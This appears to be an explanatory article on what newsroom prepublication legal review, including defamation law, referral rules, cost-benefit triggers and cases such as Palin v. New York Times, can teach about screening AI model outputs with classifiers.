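# What newsroom prepublication review can teach about screening AI outputs at scale

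## What is prepublication review, and how does it compare with screening AI outputs?

Prepublication review, or vetting, is a check of an article, script or film for legal risk before its release, meant to lower the chance of being sued and of losing the suit. Newspapers, broadcasters, book publishers and documentary makers use it, generally towards the end of a project and preferably through a lawyer. A lawyer's review of one item is called a legal read. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in *A Reporter's Guide to Pre-Publication Review* (2024), demand for vetting has grown with the number of libel suits and the size of jury verdicts against news organisations, though many journalists cannot afford it.

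Like publishers, companies that run AI models risk releasing text that could harm someone, but their models write far too much for people to read. They can screen it with software instead, and the question is how much of what publishers have learned about reviewing text under deadline applies to this screening.

### Editing, fact-checking and government clearance

Editing and copyediting are related to prepublication review, but neither focuses mainly on the risk of a lawsuit. An editor works on the whole piece, including its structure and whether it should run, and a copy editor corrects grammar and style.

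Fact-checking is a closer comparison. In *Fact-checking 101*, the journalist Brooke Borel describes it as a second look at the facts by someone independent of the writer, editor and producer, and says it is done mainly at magazines. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes the usual order of work in a newsroom with a fact-checker. The reporter hands over the draft with notes and sources, the checker proposes changes, and the story editors decide which to accept. The draft then goes to the legal department and finally to the copy desk, although some legal departments read it earlier. Full-time checkers are now rare, so most reporters check their own stories before the lawyers see them.

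Fact-checking and legal review overlap wherever a sentence accuses someone, but otherwise they look for different problems. A wrong date for a famous hurricane matters to a fact-checker but hardly at all to a lawyer. An account of a private person's illness would worry the lawyer even if it were accurate. Public Citizen's *Writing with Libel in Mind*, a guide for non-profits and bloggers, describes the reviewer's main job as finding the statements that could support a libel suit and comparing them with the source material, whether or not they have a footnote. In theory anyone who had no part in the writing could do this, but an experienced libel lawyer is better at judging which statements need checking and how good the support has to be.

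In prepublication review, a lawyer explains the risk of publishing in plain words, and the organisation decides whether to take it. *Pre-Publication/Pre-Broadcast Review* (Baranetsky, Bertoni and colleagues, 2021), a primer by four lawyers from news and book publishing, recommends starting from the question "how can I help get this published as safely as possible?"

Government agencies also use the term "prepublication review", but for a very different process. CIA officers and contractors sign a lifelong secrecy agreement, and the CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board* reads anything about intelligence that they want to make public, including novels, résumés and even tattoos. The board looks only for classified information and can take from days to months to review a manuscript. Authors must submit the text before they show it to a publisher or a family member. Under the federal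 rule in the FBI's *Prepublication Review*, an author who skips this step is in breach even if the published work contains nothing classified. A newspaper's review, by contrast, is a precaution the publisher takes for itself, and the publisher can ignore the result.

### What the review guards against

The main danger is defamation, a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or company that is made to someone else and harms the subject's reputation. Libel is defamation in written or broadcast form. The details differ between American states, but a plaintiff generally has to prove every element of the claim, so a lawyer can check a doubtful sentence against the elements one at a time.

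To be defamatory, a sentence has to state or imply a fact. The Digital Media Law Project, an online legal guide, gives "Bill is a jerk" as an example of an opinion, because nobody could prove it true or false. Adding "in my opinion" to an accusation does not make it safe. A writer who says they believe someone committed perjury has implied a fact, and under the Supreme Court's 1990 ruling in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*, that can be enough for a defamation claim.

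The stated fact must be false. A story that calls a man a convicted fraudster is materially false if he has been charged with fraud but not convicted. Minor errors don't create liability if the statement is substantially true, but the line is uncertain. Courts have disagreed, for example, on whether a person with only a misdemeanour conviction can sue over being called a "felon". Public Citizen says the First Amendment requires the plaintiff to prove falsity. The Digital Media Law Project limits that rule to public officials, public figures and matters of public concern, and warns that in purely private matters many states require the defendant to prove truth.

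The falsehood must damage someone's reputation. Baranetsky and colleagues list false reports of bankruptcy, adultery, disease and being fired among the typical cases. Writing that Bill smells is only offensive. The way material is arranged can also create a damaging meaning, as when an editor illustrates a story about sexual abuse with a stock photograph of children in a playground.

The statement need not name anyone, but readers must be able to tell whom it concerns. If a congressman has only one female aide, a story about "a female aide" to that congressman identifies her. Groups are harder to defame. In *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait* (1952), a federal court in New York let salesmen from a department store's staff of 25 sue over a slur on most of them, but did not let saleswomen from a staff of 382 sue. Companies can also sue over statements about their products or their honesty. In 2017, ABC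 settled a claim for at least $177 million over its reports on a beef product that critics called "pink slime."

The statement has to reach someone other than its subject. Repeating another person's words can also create liability, so a newspaper that quotes a witness who wrongly says a driver was drunk may be liable for the accusation, even if it names the witness. Many states make an exception, called the fair report privilege, for fair and accurate accounts of official proceedings and documents.

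In most states the plaintiff must also show actual harm, such as a lost job or mental anguish. Some states presume harm for especially serious accusations.

The last element is fault, which has two main levels. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the journalist failed to take ordinary care, for instance by printing an accusation without checking the court file that disproves it. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Media Law Handbook Chapter 11*, public officials and public figures have to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule goes back to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and actual malice does not mean ill will. Relying on one biased source and never calling the subject does not alone show actual malice, but running a story despite serious doubts about it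 may well do so. Some people are public figures for one purpose only, so a journeyman basketball player would have to prove actual malice over a story about his playing but only negligence over one about his marriage.

These levels of fault come from American law, and some other countries hold a publisher liable however careful it was. Both levels depend on what people knew or did, so they are awkward to apply to a sentence that nobody read before it went out.

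Reviewers also look for other claims. Publishing true but intimate facts, such as a private person's sexual history, can lead to a privacy claim if doing so is highly offensive and the facts are not newsworthy. Printing too much of someone else's work, including a leaked corporate memo, can lead to a copyright claim. Newsgathering claims concern how reporters got the material, for example by trespass or secret recording, and can succeed even if the story never runs.

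### How a classifier screens an output

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT writes a response, or output, to each request. Before the user sees it, a second program called a classifier can estimate the chance that the text belongs to a given category, such as harmful accusations, often as a score between 0 and 1. The company blocks outputs that score above a preset threshold or sends them for further review, and the rest go to the user.

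Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in its machine-learning course, illustrates the last step with spam. One email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter marks both as spam, and with a threshold of 0.95, it marks only the first. The right threshold depends on how rare spam is and on whether losing a real email is worse than receiving a junk one.

Three measures describe how well such a filter works. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 10 that contain a harmful accusation and 90 that are acceptable. The classifier flags 17 outputs, 8 harmful and 9 acceptable.

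- Recall is the share of bad items that the check catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are bad: 8 of 17, or about 47%.

So a filter that catches most of the bad outputs and flags only a tenth of the good ones is still wrong about most of the outputs it flags, because there are so many more good outputs than bad ones. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, hides this. The classifier got 89 of the 100 right, but a program that flagged nothing would have got 90. For this reason, Google advises against relying on accuracy when one class is rare.

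Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer acceptable outputs but miss more bad ones. At a higher setting, the same classifier might flag only 5 of the bad outputs and 1 acceptable one.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged, of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged, of 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | about 1% |
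| Precision | about 47% | about 83% |

Alarms are now mostly justified, and half of the harmful accusations reach users.

A classifier also has less information than a lawyer. Public Citizen tells authors to send their supporting documents along with the draft, since nobody can review it without them. A program that scores only the text can detect that a sentence accuses a named person of fraud, but not whether the accusation is true or whether "a female aide" means one particular woman. Falsity and identification both depend on facts outside the text, so such a classifier can at best find sentences that would be dangerous if they were wrong.

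### One item for many readers, many items for one reader each

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If each message got one reply and each reply took a minute to review, checking one day's output would take about 5.2 million people working an eight-hour shift. Use has probably risen since. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry put active users at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months.

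Many people read each newspaper article, but only one person reads each model output, so an hour of a lawyer's time on an article protects many readers while an hour spent on an output protects one conversation. An error in an article reaches the whole readership, which may well include the subject and other people who know the truth and will complain. A false accusation in a model output reaches a single person, who may have no means of recognising it as false, and its subject may never hear of it.

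A single AI output tends to do less damage than a front-page story, and its errors are less likely to be noticed. But unlike two reporters' mistakes, a model's errors can share a cause. One flaw can produce the same false claim, in different words, for everyone who asks a similar question, so a lawyer has no single text to strike it from.

Prepublication review also allows more time than screening AI outputs. A libel reviewer wants the finished draft, with headlines and captions in place, and the newsroom holds the article until the reviewer responds. A model produces an output only after a user asks for it, and the user expects it within seconds, so any review of the output itself has to happen in that time.

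Like AI companies, publishers have never had lawyers review everything they produce. They choose which items to review, price the risk in the rest, mainly through insurance, and correct errors after publication. These practices developed for fixed texts with known audiences. An AI company that wants to use them has to choose which outputs to review when nobody has read them, price the risk of errors that may share one cause, and correct a statement that each reader saw in a different form.

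## How do publishers decide which items a lawyer reads?

Large publishers leave much of this choice to their journalists, who send the lawyers whatever worries them. At Reach, which owns the Daily Mirror, the Daily Express and dozens of local papers, the legal team waits for people to bring it an issue and then advises, as general counsel Nicki Schroeder explains in Global Legal Post's *‘We’re seeing a lot of AI-generated complaints coming through’*. She has about nine lawyers in Britain and Ireland, plus some consultants, for more than 120 brands, and her department also handles complaints and commercial contracts.

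The Guardian's lawyers see only some of its articles too. Gill Phillips, its former director of editorial legal services, wrote in the newspaper that her small team could be sent up to 50 articles a day, and that not every article needs a legal read. The figure is a few years old, since Phillips left the post in 2023, according to *Gill Phillips*, a profile on the website of the legal consultancy R&C. If three lawyers divided 50 articles among themselves over an eight-hour day, each article would get just under half an hour.

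Daily papers finish many of their pages in the evening, so some hire night lawyers, usually freelances who work a shift and read copy as it comes in. In a 2013 interview on the media law blog Inforrm, Phillips said that the Guardian's in-house team did most of the reading before publication and could call on a small group of night lawyers. Reach also uses freelances in the evenings and at weekends. Lawyers who read the pages themselves, rather than waiting for questions, can notice problems that no reporter has raised.

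Many journalists have no lawyer to ask. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press wrote its guide partly to help them look for the main risks in their own stories, but a reporter checking their own story may well miss the same risks they missed while writing it. The committee's lawyers offer free vetting only to journalists who come through three partner organisations. It refers others to ProJourn, a programme it runs with Microsoft and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The Student Press Law Center reviews American student journalists' work for free, but warns them that it cannot give a formal legal opinion.

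### Decisions that journalists must refer

Publishers list in advance some decisions that journalists must refer to someone more senior or more specialised. Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026) contains many such rules. A reporter who wants to name a suspect before the police bring charges must discuss it with the lawyers and get a senior duty editor's approval, because the UK Supreme Court has ruled that people under investigation can generally expect privacy until they are charged. Paying a criminal for a story, going undercover and commissioning an article from a child also involve both the lawyers and a senior editor. Other decisions need to go only to a senior editor, including whether to quote an anonymous insult, print graphic details from an inquest or make significant use of generative AI.

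In London, only the editor-in-chief and four other named posts count as senior duty editors for this purpose. A regular anonymous column needs approval from an even smaller group.

The BBC also has mandatory referrals in its Editorial Guidelines, for decisions that programme-makers may not take alone. Under the Guidelines, the more contentious an issue is, the higher the referral goes. The current edition replaced the 2019 one and took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

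Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, calls the practice upward referral. In a letter on the freedom-of-information site Right to Know, under the title *Journalism Employment*, the ABC said it trains staff in its editorial policies and relies on upward referral to make programme teams discuss difficult material, rather than assessing each journalist's work for balance. The news site Crikey described a proposal by Paul Chadwick, then the ABC's director of editorial policies, to extend upward referral to confidential sources. Reporters would have to refer any promise of confidentiality to an executive senior enough for what was at stake, because the promise would bind the organisation.

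Several of these rules concern what a journalist does before there is a draft. A lawyer who sees only the finished work may never learn about a payment, a hidden camera or a promise to a source. Baranetsky and colleagues point out that if a television producer enters someone's home without consent, the homeowner can still sue for trespass even if an editor has cut the footage.

Other risks change from day to day. In Britain, legal restrictions on reporting a criminal case begin when the police make an arrest, so an arrest can make it unlawful to print a suspect's earlier convictions, even if it was safe to do so that morning. The Guardian's lawyers regularly email notices about active cases, which its journalists have to read.

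### Triggers

Somebody has to recognise the risk in items that are neither plainly harmless nor subject to mandatory referral. To help, media lawyers have drawn up lists of triggers, which are features that should send an item to a lawyer or a senior editor. The best-known kind is a list of people who sue. The Media Law Resource Center's *Prepublication/Prebroadcast Checklist* (2005), which an American association of media lawyers wrote for its members, lists groups that file a disproportionate number of lawsuits: business people, corporations, judges, police officers, teachers, doctors, lawyers, criminal suspects, entertainers and children. The 2021 primer by Baranetsky and colleagues has nearly the same list, with prisoners added. The Reporters Committee adds academics and wealthy people, and explains that professionals such as doctors and lawyers depend on their reputations for their living.

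These lists reflect lawyers' experience and come without figures, so an editor can't tell from them whether a doctor is twice or twenty times as likely to sue as a plumber. The meaning of "disproportionate" is also unclear. Judges and police officers are often in the news, so they could file many of the lawsuits without being more likely than others to sue over any one story.

The 2005 checklist also recommends circling every potential plaintiff in a script and knowing the "red flag" words. It doesn't list those words, but elsewhere it warns about terms with precise legal meanings, such as "bankrupt", "murder", "under investigation" and "charged with". A reporter can easily use one of these terms loosely and accuse someone of more than the documents support.

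The Reporters Committee suggests checking whether anyone in the story, including minor characters, has sued for defamation before. It also names topics that have led to more lawsuits than others, including white nationalism, sexual assault and political corruption. Stories about farm products carry a special risk in American states with "food libel" laws. In the "pink slime" case, a meat company sued the American network ABC for $1.9 billion, and South Dakota's law could have tripled that.

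Confidential sources trigger legal review because they make a lawsuit harder for the publisher to win, though not necessarily more likely. A newspaper that has promised never to name its source may be unable to use that person's evidence to show that the story was true, or that the paper had good reason to believe it.

These triggers are signs that an error would be expensive, not that the story is wrong. An editor can spot most of them in seconds without knowing much law.

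### When a legal read is worth its cost

Phillips has described her job as "risk assessment", according to JMSC's *Online Business Site “Quartz” Pushing New Journalism Model* (2013), an article from the University of Hong Kong's journalism school. Newsrooms don't normally calculate the risk of each story, but their habits make sense as a rough version of one rule. A lawyer should read an item when

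(chance of a claim) × (cost of a claim) × (share of that cost that a read removes) > cost of the read.

Besides any damages, a lawsuit costs the publisher legal fees and staff time, even if it fails. The Reporters Committee gives the example of *Under the Gun*, a 2016 documentary in which the film-makers edited an interview so that members of a gun-rights group seemed to have no answer to a question. The group sued over the 12-second clip. The film-makers won, but the case went to an appeal court and lasted until 2018.

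A lawyer's read can reduce this cost by removing a sentence that would have caused a lawsuit, or by improving the evidence behind it so that the publisher is more likely to win.

The table applies the rule to a report of a fraud arrest that names the suspect and to a recipe for lentil soup. All the figures are illustrative, including the lawyer's rate of £120 an hour.

| | Crime report | Recipe |
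|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cost of a claim | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Share of the cost that a read removes | 50% | 50% |
| Expected saving from a read | £100 | 5p |
| Cost of the read | £50 (25 minutes) | £10 (5 minutes) |

The lawyer should read the crime report and skip the recipe. With these figures, reading the crime report pays for itself whenever the chance of a claim is above 1 in 1,000. Most of the stories a newsroom sends to its lawyers under this rule would never have led to a claim, even without review.

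For the recipe, the chance would have to be above 1 in 5,000, 200 times the figure in the table. A single clause could raise it that far. If the introduction says that a named chef lost his last job for poisoning customers, the article accuses an identifiable person whose living depends on his reputation.

Each trigger affects some part of the calculation. A claim is more likely if the subject has sued before, and it costs more if a food libel law applies. A lawyer who gets a draft ten minutes before the deadline has no time to check the documents, so the read removes less of the risk. This is one reason the Media Law Resource Center advises lawyers to avoid last-minute vetting and to ask for early warning of investigations.

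The figures also depend on the country and change over time. In Britain the publisher generally has to prove that a defamatory statement was true or that another defence applies, so the same story can be harder to defend there than in the United States. But Schroeder says ordinary libel actions are now rare in Britain, which she attributes partly to lower damages and partly to the Defamation Act of 2013, which requires claimants to show serious harm. Her team is also receiving more complaints written with AI tools. Many are unfounded, and a few have led to hopeless court proceedings. Such complaints increase the number of claims but probably lower the average cost per claim.

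The rule needs two adjustments in practice. The first is for the lawyers' limited time. When 50 articles arrive in a day, reading one leaves less time for the others. Suppose an investigation would take an hour to read and save an expected £1,000, while a crime report would take 25 minutes and save £100. The lawyer should start with the investigation and may never reach the crime report, even though reading it would have saved a net £50.

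Second, the rule gives the same weight to a certain loss of £100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £100,000, even though the larger loss could put a small publisher out of business. A small publisher should therefore have a lawyer read more items than the rule suggests, unless an insurer carries most of the loss.

A more serious objection is that the rule counts only the publisher's losses. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer is unlikely to sue, however badly a false story hurts them, so a publisher that followed the rule strictly would check stories about rich people more carefully than stories about poor people. Some of the Guardian's mandatory referrals correct for this. Its journalists need a senior editor's permission to identify a victim of sexual assault, even where the law allows it, and must consult a senior editor before publishing particularly graphic details from an inquest. Both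 requirements apply whether or not anybody is likely to sue.

### The items that nobody sends

All this selection depends on somebody recognising the risk. If the reporter and the editor both think an item is harmless, the lawyer never sees it.

Suppose journalists send lawyers 80% of the risky items, and a lawyer's review halves the expected cost of each one. If the items the journalists miss are as dangerous as the ones they send, review removes 40% of the total expected cost. Better lawyers could raise that figure to at most 80%, because the journalists' recall, in classifier terms, limits what review can achieve.

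Nobody seems to have measured this recall. A publisher could estimate it by having lawyers read a random sample of the articles that no one had sent them, but under the expected-loss rule most of those reads would look like a waste of money. A cheaper method would be to count how many past claims concerned items that no lawyer had read, but this would miss every case in which the injured person did not complain.

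The lawyers' own guides provide some indirect evidence. Baranetsky and colleagues warn that the person who sues is often someone the story mentions only briefly. This is plausible, because a reporter who has spent weeks documenting the main accusation may describe the target's former business partner in half a sentence from memory. Similarly, a photograph of a couple leaving an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting may also show strangers in the background.

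The warning suggests that checking only the main target is not enough, but it doesn't prove that minor characters are riskier. Lawyers read the passages about the main target closely and fix many of the problems there, so the remaining lawsuits would tend to come from people they paid less attention to.

Legal review can also miss headlines, captions and trailers. The Media Law Resource Center notes that night editors often add headlines and captions late, and that promotions departments may write broadcast trailers without showing them to the reporter or the lawyer. A trailer might turn a charge of "third degree sexual assault" into "rape". In such a case, someone recognised the story as risky and a lawyer read it, but the dangerous words were added later. The checklist therefore tells lawyers to stay with a story and review it again after the final edit.

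### Software that flags risky copy

Software can check every item, so it does not depend on a journalist noticing a risk. At least one newsroom already requires such a check, though for bias rather than legal risk. Roush (2025) reported in *Law360 stories now must go through AI-powered “bias” tool* that every story at the legal news service Law360 has to pass through the tool before publication.

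The Irish company CaliberAI applied the idea to defamation in 2020. Its founders include Conor Brady, a former editor of the Irish Times, and his son Neil. They found no collection of defamatory sentences to train a program on, so they built one. According to Silicon Republic, a technology news site, the main product was a browser extension that worked much like a spellchecker. It warned writers when they typed something with a high risk of being defamatory, but they could still publish it. ADAPT Centre's *Neil Brady* (2021) describes the aim as flagging text for human review.

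*Double Check for Defamation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the system looks for claims that a person or group did something illegal, immoral or taboo, and assesses whether they meet the legal definition of defamation. The Optimist Daily lists the main signs as an explicit name, a claim presented as fact, and taboo language or ideas. A program like this could well flag the sentence about the chef in the recipe, which has all three. It would be more likely to miss the one about the congressman's unnamed "female aide". Like other programs that are given only the text, it also cannot reliably tell whether an accusation is true. Newer language models can probably recognise more people who are identified only indirectly.

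More than 50 people at over 30 news organisations, including the Guardian, the Financial Times and the New York Times, tried CaliberAI's early version. Silicon Republic's account of the trial has no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how many risky items the software found that journalists would have missed. False alarms matter too. Suppose a newspaper publishes 500 articles a day, of which 20 are risky. If the software wrongly flagged a tenth of the other 480 and an editor forwarded every flag, the lawyers would receive 48 harmless articles on top of the risky ones. That would roughly double the work of a team that already gets up to 50 articles a day.

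CaliberAI showed its warnings to the writer first, which avoids this problem. But the writer then has to decide whether a warning is worth acting on, and may dismiss it for the same reason the sentence seemed harmless in the first place.

Software can also shorten the legal read. CJR's *A Law School Clinic's Latest Venture* (2024) describes a defamation-review tool that the Yale professor Scott Shapiro was developing with law and computing students. They trained a language model on memos from Yale's legal clinic for documentary film-makers and added a second program to check that the cases it cited were real. Before the tool was finished, Shapiro estimated that it could process a rough cut of a film in minutes and that a lawyer would need perhaps an hour to check the result, compared with days for an ordinary review.

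If savings of that size were possible for news articles, the expected-loss rule would justify many more reads. Cutting the cost of reading the crime report from £50 to £5 would lower the break-even chance of a claim from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, if the cheaper read caught as much. The recipe would still not be worth reading, even for £1, because the expected saving would be only 5p.

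## What does a lawyer's review involve, and does it work?

Tofel (2022), who was the first in-house newsroom lawyer at The Wall Street Journal, writes in *Elements of Nonprofit News Management Chapter 5* that a lawyer reviewing a story has to assume the reporter got the facts right. The lawyer can double-check a pivotal fact, but checking all of them would cost far too much.

The lawyer also reads the story from the point of view of the person it criticises. David McCraw, the New York Times's newsroom lawyer, wrote in a 2019 essay in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that he looks for an innocent explanation, such as a good-faith mistake, that the person's lawyers could build from the same facts.

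### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a reporter in an American town has written this invented sentence:

*Councilwoman Dana Whitlock and her allies on the planning committee took bribes from Harrow Homes to approve its new development.*

The reporter's evidence is a criminal complaint, the court document that sets out the charges. It accuses Whitlock of accepting $20,000 from a consultant to Harrow Homes in return for her vote.

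The lawyer starts by marking everyone who could sue, which here means four potential plaintiffs. The sentence names two of them, Whitlock and Harrow Homes. It doesn't name the two allies, but local readers can work out who they are because the committee has only five members and its minutes show which two voted with Whitlock.

Next, the lawyer marks each factual claim about them. There are four: Whitlock took bribes, her two colleagues took bribes, Harrow Homes paid the bribes, and the money bought the approval.

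The lawyer then compares each claim with the complaint. The complaint doesn't mention the two colleagues, so the lawyer cuts them from the sentence. According to the complaint, a consultant, not the company, paid the money. No court has convicted Whitlock, and the complaint shows only that prosecutors accuse her, so the lawyer changes "took bribes" to "was charged with taking bribes", which the complaint proves. The reporter must also check that prosecutors haven't since dropped the charge.

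The quality of the evidence also matters. To support a claim about a donation to a politician, for example, Public Citizen prefers official campaign finance records to a newspaper article. If the source is an interview, the reviewer should see the notes or hear the recording.

A sentence can agree with the documents it relies on and still suggest something false. Readers may assume that Harrow Homes knew about the payment, so the lawyer adds that the complaint does not accuse the company. The page also has a photograph of Whitlock sitting between the two colleagues, which again suggests the accusation the lawyer has just removed, so the lawyer asks for a picture of Whitlock alone.

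The lawyer next checks for privilege, a legal protection that can apply even if the accusation is false. The fair report privilege may cover an accurate account of the complaint, but not the newspaper's own assertion that Whitlock took bribes. The lawyer reads the complaint itself rather than a summary, and adds "according to a complaint filed in county court" so readers know where the accusation comes from.

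The lawyer also asks whether the reporter gave Whitlock and Harrow Homes a fair chance to respond. The Media Law Resource Center tells lawyers to check how the reporter sent the questions, whether they arrived, and whether they went out at night or on a weekend or holiday. A request for comment can itself be defamatory, for instance if the reporter leaves the accusation with Whitlock's receptionist.

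A response from the story's subject may expose a mistake before publication, and it also helps the publisher if the subject sues. Leish, Black and colleagues (2006) list ignoring the plaintiff's denials and relying on a single source among the arguments that public figures usually make to show actual malice. Tofel recommends a "no surprises" approach partly because people who have had a fair hearing are less likely to sue. In this case, Whitlock's lawyer replies that the consultant was repaying a loan.

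The lawyer now proposes new wording:

*Prosecutors have charged Councilwoman Dana Whitlock with taking $20,000 in bribes from a consultant to Harrow Homes in return for her vote on the company's new development, according to a complaint filed in county court. The complaint does not accuse the company. Whitlock's lawyer says the money was the repayment of a loan.*

That evening, an editor adds the headline "Councilwoman took builder's bribes". It states the accusation as fact again and suggests that the company paid. The lawyer catches this only by rereading the story after the final edit, and changes the headline to "Councilwoman charged with bribery". The same check should cover the web version and any trailer or press release. A reporter discussing the story live on the radio could still say "took bribes".

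The new version is safer but less informative. If Whitlock did take the money, the first draft was right about her, but readers now learn only that she was accused and denied it.

### Who decides, and who sees the record

The lawyer advises and the editor decides what to publish. In its *Prepublication / Prebroadcast Review Outline* (2003), the Media Law Resource Center reminds lawyers that they are not the reporter and should avoid writing the story. Their client is the news organisation, whose interests can differ from the reporter's, for example if the reporter has promised a source something the organisation would not have approved. The center therefore recommends having an editor in the room as well.

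A lawyer's advice can make a story safer without removing anything from it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Getting the story out* (2019) describes how McCraw helped two Times reporters who were about to reveal a classified American programme to disrupt North Korean missile tests. He suggested publishing a second article that brought together what budget requests, speeches and other unclassified documents already showed. If the government objected, the newspaper could reply that much of the information was already public.

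A review leaves a record of drafts, notes, emails and decisions. How useful that record is in a lawsuit depends on the country. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 can protect publishers even if a statement was false, provided it was on a matter of public interest and they reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Dated notes can help prove that the belief was reasonable by showing what the reporter knew, whom they asked for comment and why the editor went ahead.

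In the United States, the plaintiff can demand many of the same records. The Supreme Court ruled in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979) that plaintiffs who must prove actual malice may ask journalists about their thoughts and editorial decisions. Confidential legal advice generally stays private, but a publisher that cites its lawyer's approval as proof of care may have to disclose the advice.

Reporters' emails usually lack that protection, so the Media Law Resource Center tells lawyers to check them for signs of bias. When the Satanic Temple sued Newsweek, the court found that an email from the article's author could support a finding of bias, according to Mondaq's *Recent decision shows the heavy burden of actual malice in defamation suits*. Newsweek had also not asked the Temple for comment, but the trial court still ruled for the magazine because the Temple had too little evidence of actual malice.

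### The Palin editorial

On 14 June 2017, a gunman shot at Republican members of Congress during baseball practice. That evening the New York Times published an editorial that compared the attack with a 2011 shooting in Arizona, in which six people died and the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords was badly wounded. The editorial said that in Arizona "the link to political incitement was clear". It then described a map from the political action committee of Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, that showed crosshairs over Giffords's district. Nobody had established a connection between the map and the shooting.

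The trial judge's 2022 opinion gives the best account of the editing. Gibbs (2022), a lawyer in another libel case, sent it to the Supreme Court. The first draft mentioned the map but did not say that it had led to the shooting, and it linked to an ABC News article which said that no connection had been made. James Bennet, the editor in charge of the page, thought the draft read too much like a news story. With a print deadline of about 8 p.m., he rewrote it himself without opening the link and added the words that Palin later sued over.

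Bennet sent the new version to the original writer at about 7:20 p.m. and asked her to take a look. She glanced at it and replied that it looked great. Another editor read the disputed paragraphs and saw no problem. The fact-checker opened the ABC article, but only to look for details such as dates and the number of districts. She changed "weeks" to "months" in the sentence about the map, and did not recall checking the claim of a clear link. A copy editor corrected the number of people shot in the new attack from five to four.

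The judge's detailed account names all these people but no lawyer, so probably no lawyer read the editorial, though the judge doesn't say so outright. A lawyer might well have caught the error, since the text connected a named politician to a mass murder. Comparing the editorial with its first draft, as the Media Law Resource Center recommends for problem passages, would have shown that the accusation was new.

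The reviewers corrected small facts but missed the important error, perhaps because it read like part of the argument rather than something to look up. More readings would not necessarily have helped, because the review lacked someone who knew the Arizona case or thought to check it. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the New York Times editorial page got sued by Sarah Palin* (2020) points out that the Times's own news story that night said no connection had been established. A columnist at the paper emailed Bennet about the mistake less than an hour after publication.

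Palin lost her 2022 trial, but an appeals court ordered a new one. According to ABA Journal's *2nd Circuit cites push notifications to jurors as one reason*, the court said the first jury should have seen three older Times opinion articles that cast doubt on the link. Bennet had testified that he "must have read" them. A newspaper's archive can therefore be used as evidence of what its editors knew.

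On 22 April 2025, the second jury deliberated for about two hours and also found the Times not liable, according to Axios' *Sarah Palin loses defamation retrial against NYT* (2025). The judge refused a third trial that December. Law&Crime's *Sarah Palin kept defamation lawsuit she lost twice going for nearly 9 years* reports that Palin withdrew her next appeal in spring 2026 to try mediation, with the option of reviving it by 10 April.

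Although its review had not worked, the Times won because Palin could not prove actual malice. The litigation over two paragraphs written in a hurry lasted nearly nine years.

### When the source is wrong

Rolling Stone had much more time. In November 2014 it published "A Rape on Campus", in which a student called Jackie described a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity. Her account was soon discredited, the police found no evidence to support it, and the magazine retracted the article in April 2015.

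The reporter had worked on the story for months, and a fact-checker had spoken to Jackie. Rolling Stone later asked Columbia Journalism School to investigate, and the investigation blamed the reporting, editing, supervision and fact-checking. The reporter had not found the man Jackie accused of leading the attack or spoken to three friends who met Jackie that night and later contradicted her account. The magazine asked the fraternity for comment but did not give it the details it needed to check the accusation.

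Columbia's investigators concentrated on the journalists, so the case is weaker evidence about what lawyers can miss. But legal review has the same weakness. A reviewer who compares the draft with the reporter's notes will find where the two differ, but if the notes accurately record a false story, the draft will pass. To catch the error, the reviewer has to ask who is missing from the notes, and the editor has to be willing to delay the story until the reporter finds them.

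In November 2016, a federal jury found the reporter, the magazine and its publisher liable for defaming Nicole Eramo, a university administrator whom the article portrayed as indifferent to Jackie's case. The jury awarded her $3 million. Eramo had to prove actual malice, and the jury found that she had, so the rule that protected the Times against Palin does not protect every publisher that makes a mistake about a public figure.

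In August 2026, the Times lost a case over a bad source. In 2023 it had wrongly reported that Kai Spears, a University of Alabama basketball player, was in a car at the scene of a fatal shooting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025) noted that the article identified Spears "unequivocally" and attributed the information to a single source only near the end. A jury awarded him $9.25 million, according to the Associated Press' *New York Times correction over a college basketball player wrongly named* (2026). The Times called the error an honest mistake and said the verdict was contrary to law.

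A lawyer could have questioned how certain the article sounded or asked for a second source, but could not have told from the text that the source was wrong. Competition makes it harder to wait for more evidence. *The Gist of It* (McCann and Chavez-Salinas, 2026) discusses the Spears case and argues that publishers should put accuracy before speed. It also cites a 1999 study in which journalists blamed errors on deadline pressure more often than on anything else.

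### How many lawsuits does review prevent?

Nobody seems to have measured whether a lawyer's review works. Comparing reviewed stories with unreviewed ones would be misleading, because lawyers get the riskiest stories. The reviewed stories could lead to more lawsuits even if every review helped.

An experiment would avoid this problem, but it would have to be very large. In the earlier example, a crime report had a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a claim. Suppose a legal read halves that chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 23,500 reports read by a lawyer and another 23,500 that weren't. A newspaper with 20 such reports a day would need more than six years to run the experiment, and would have to publish half the reports without legal review.

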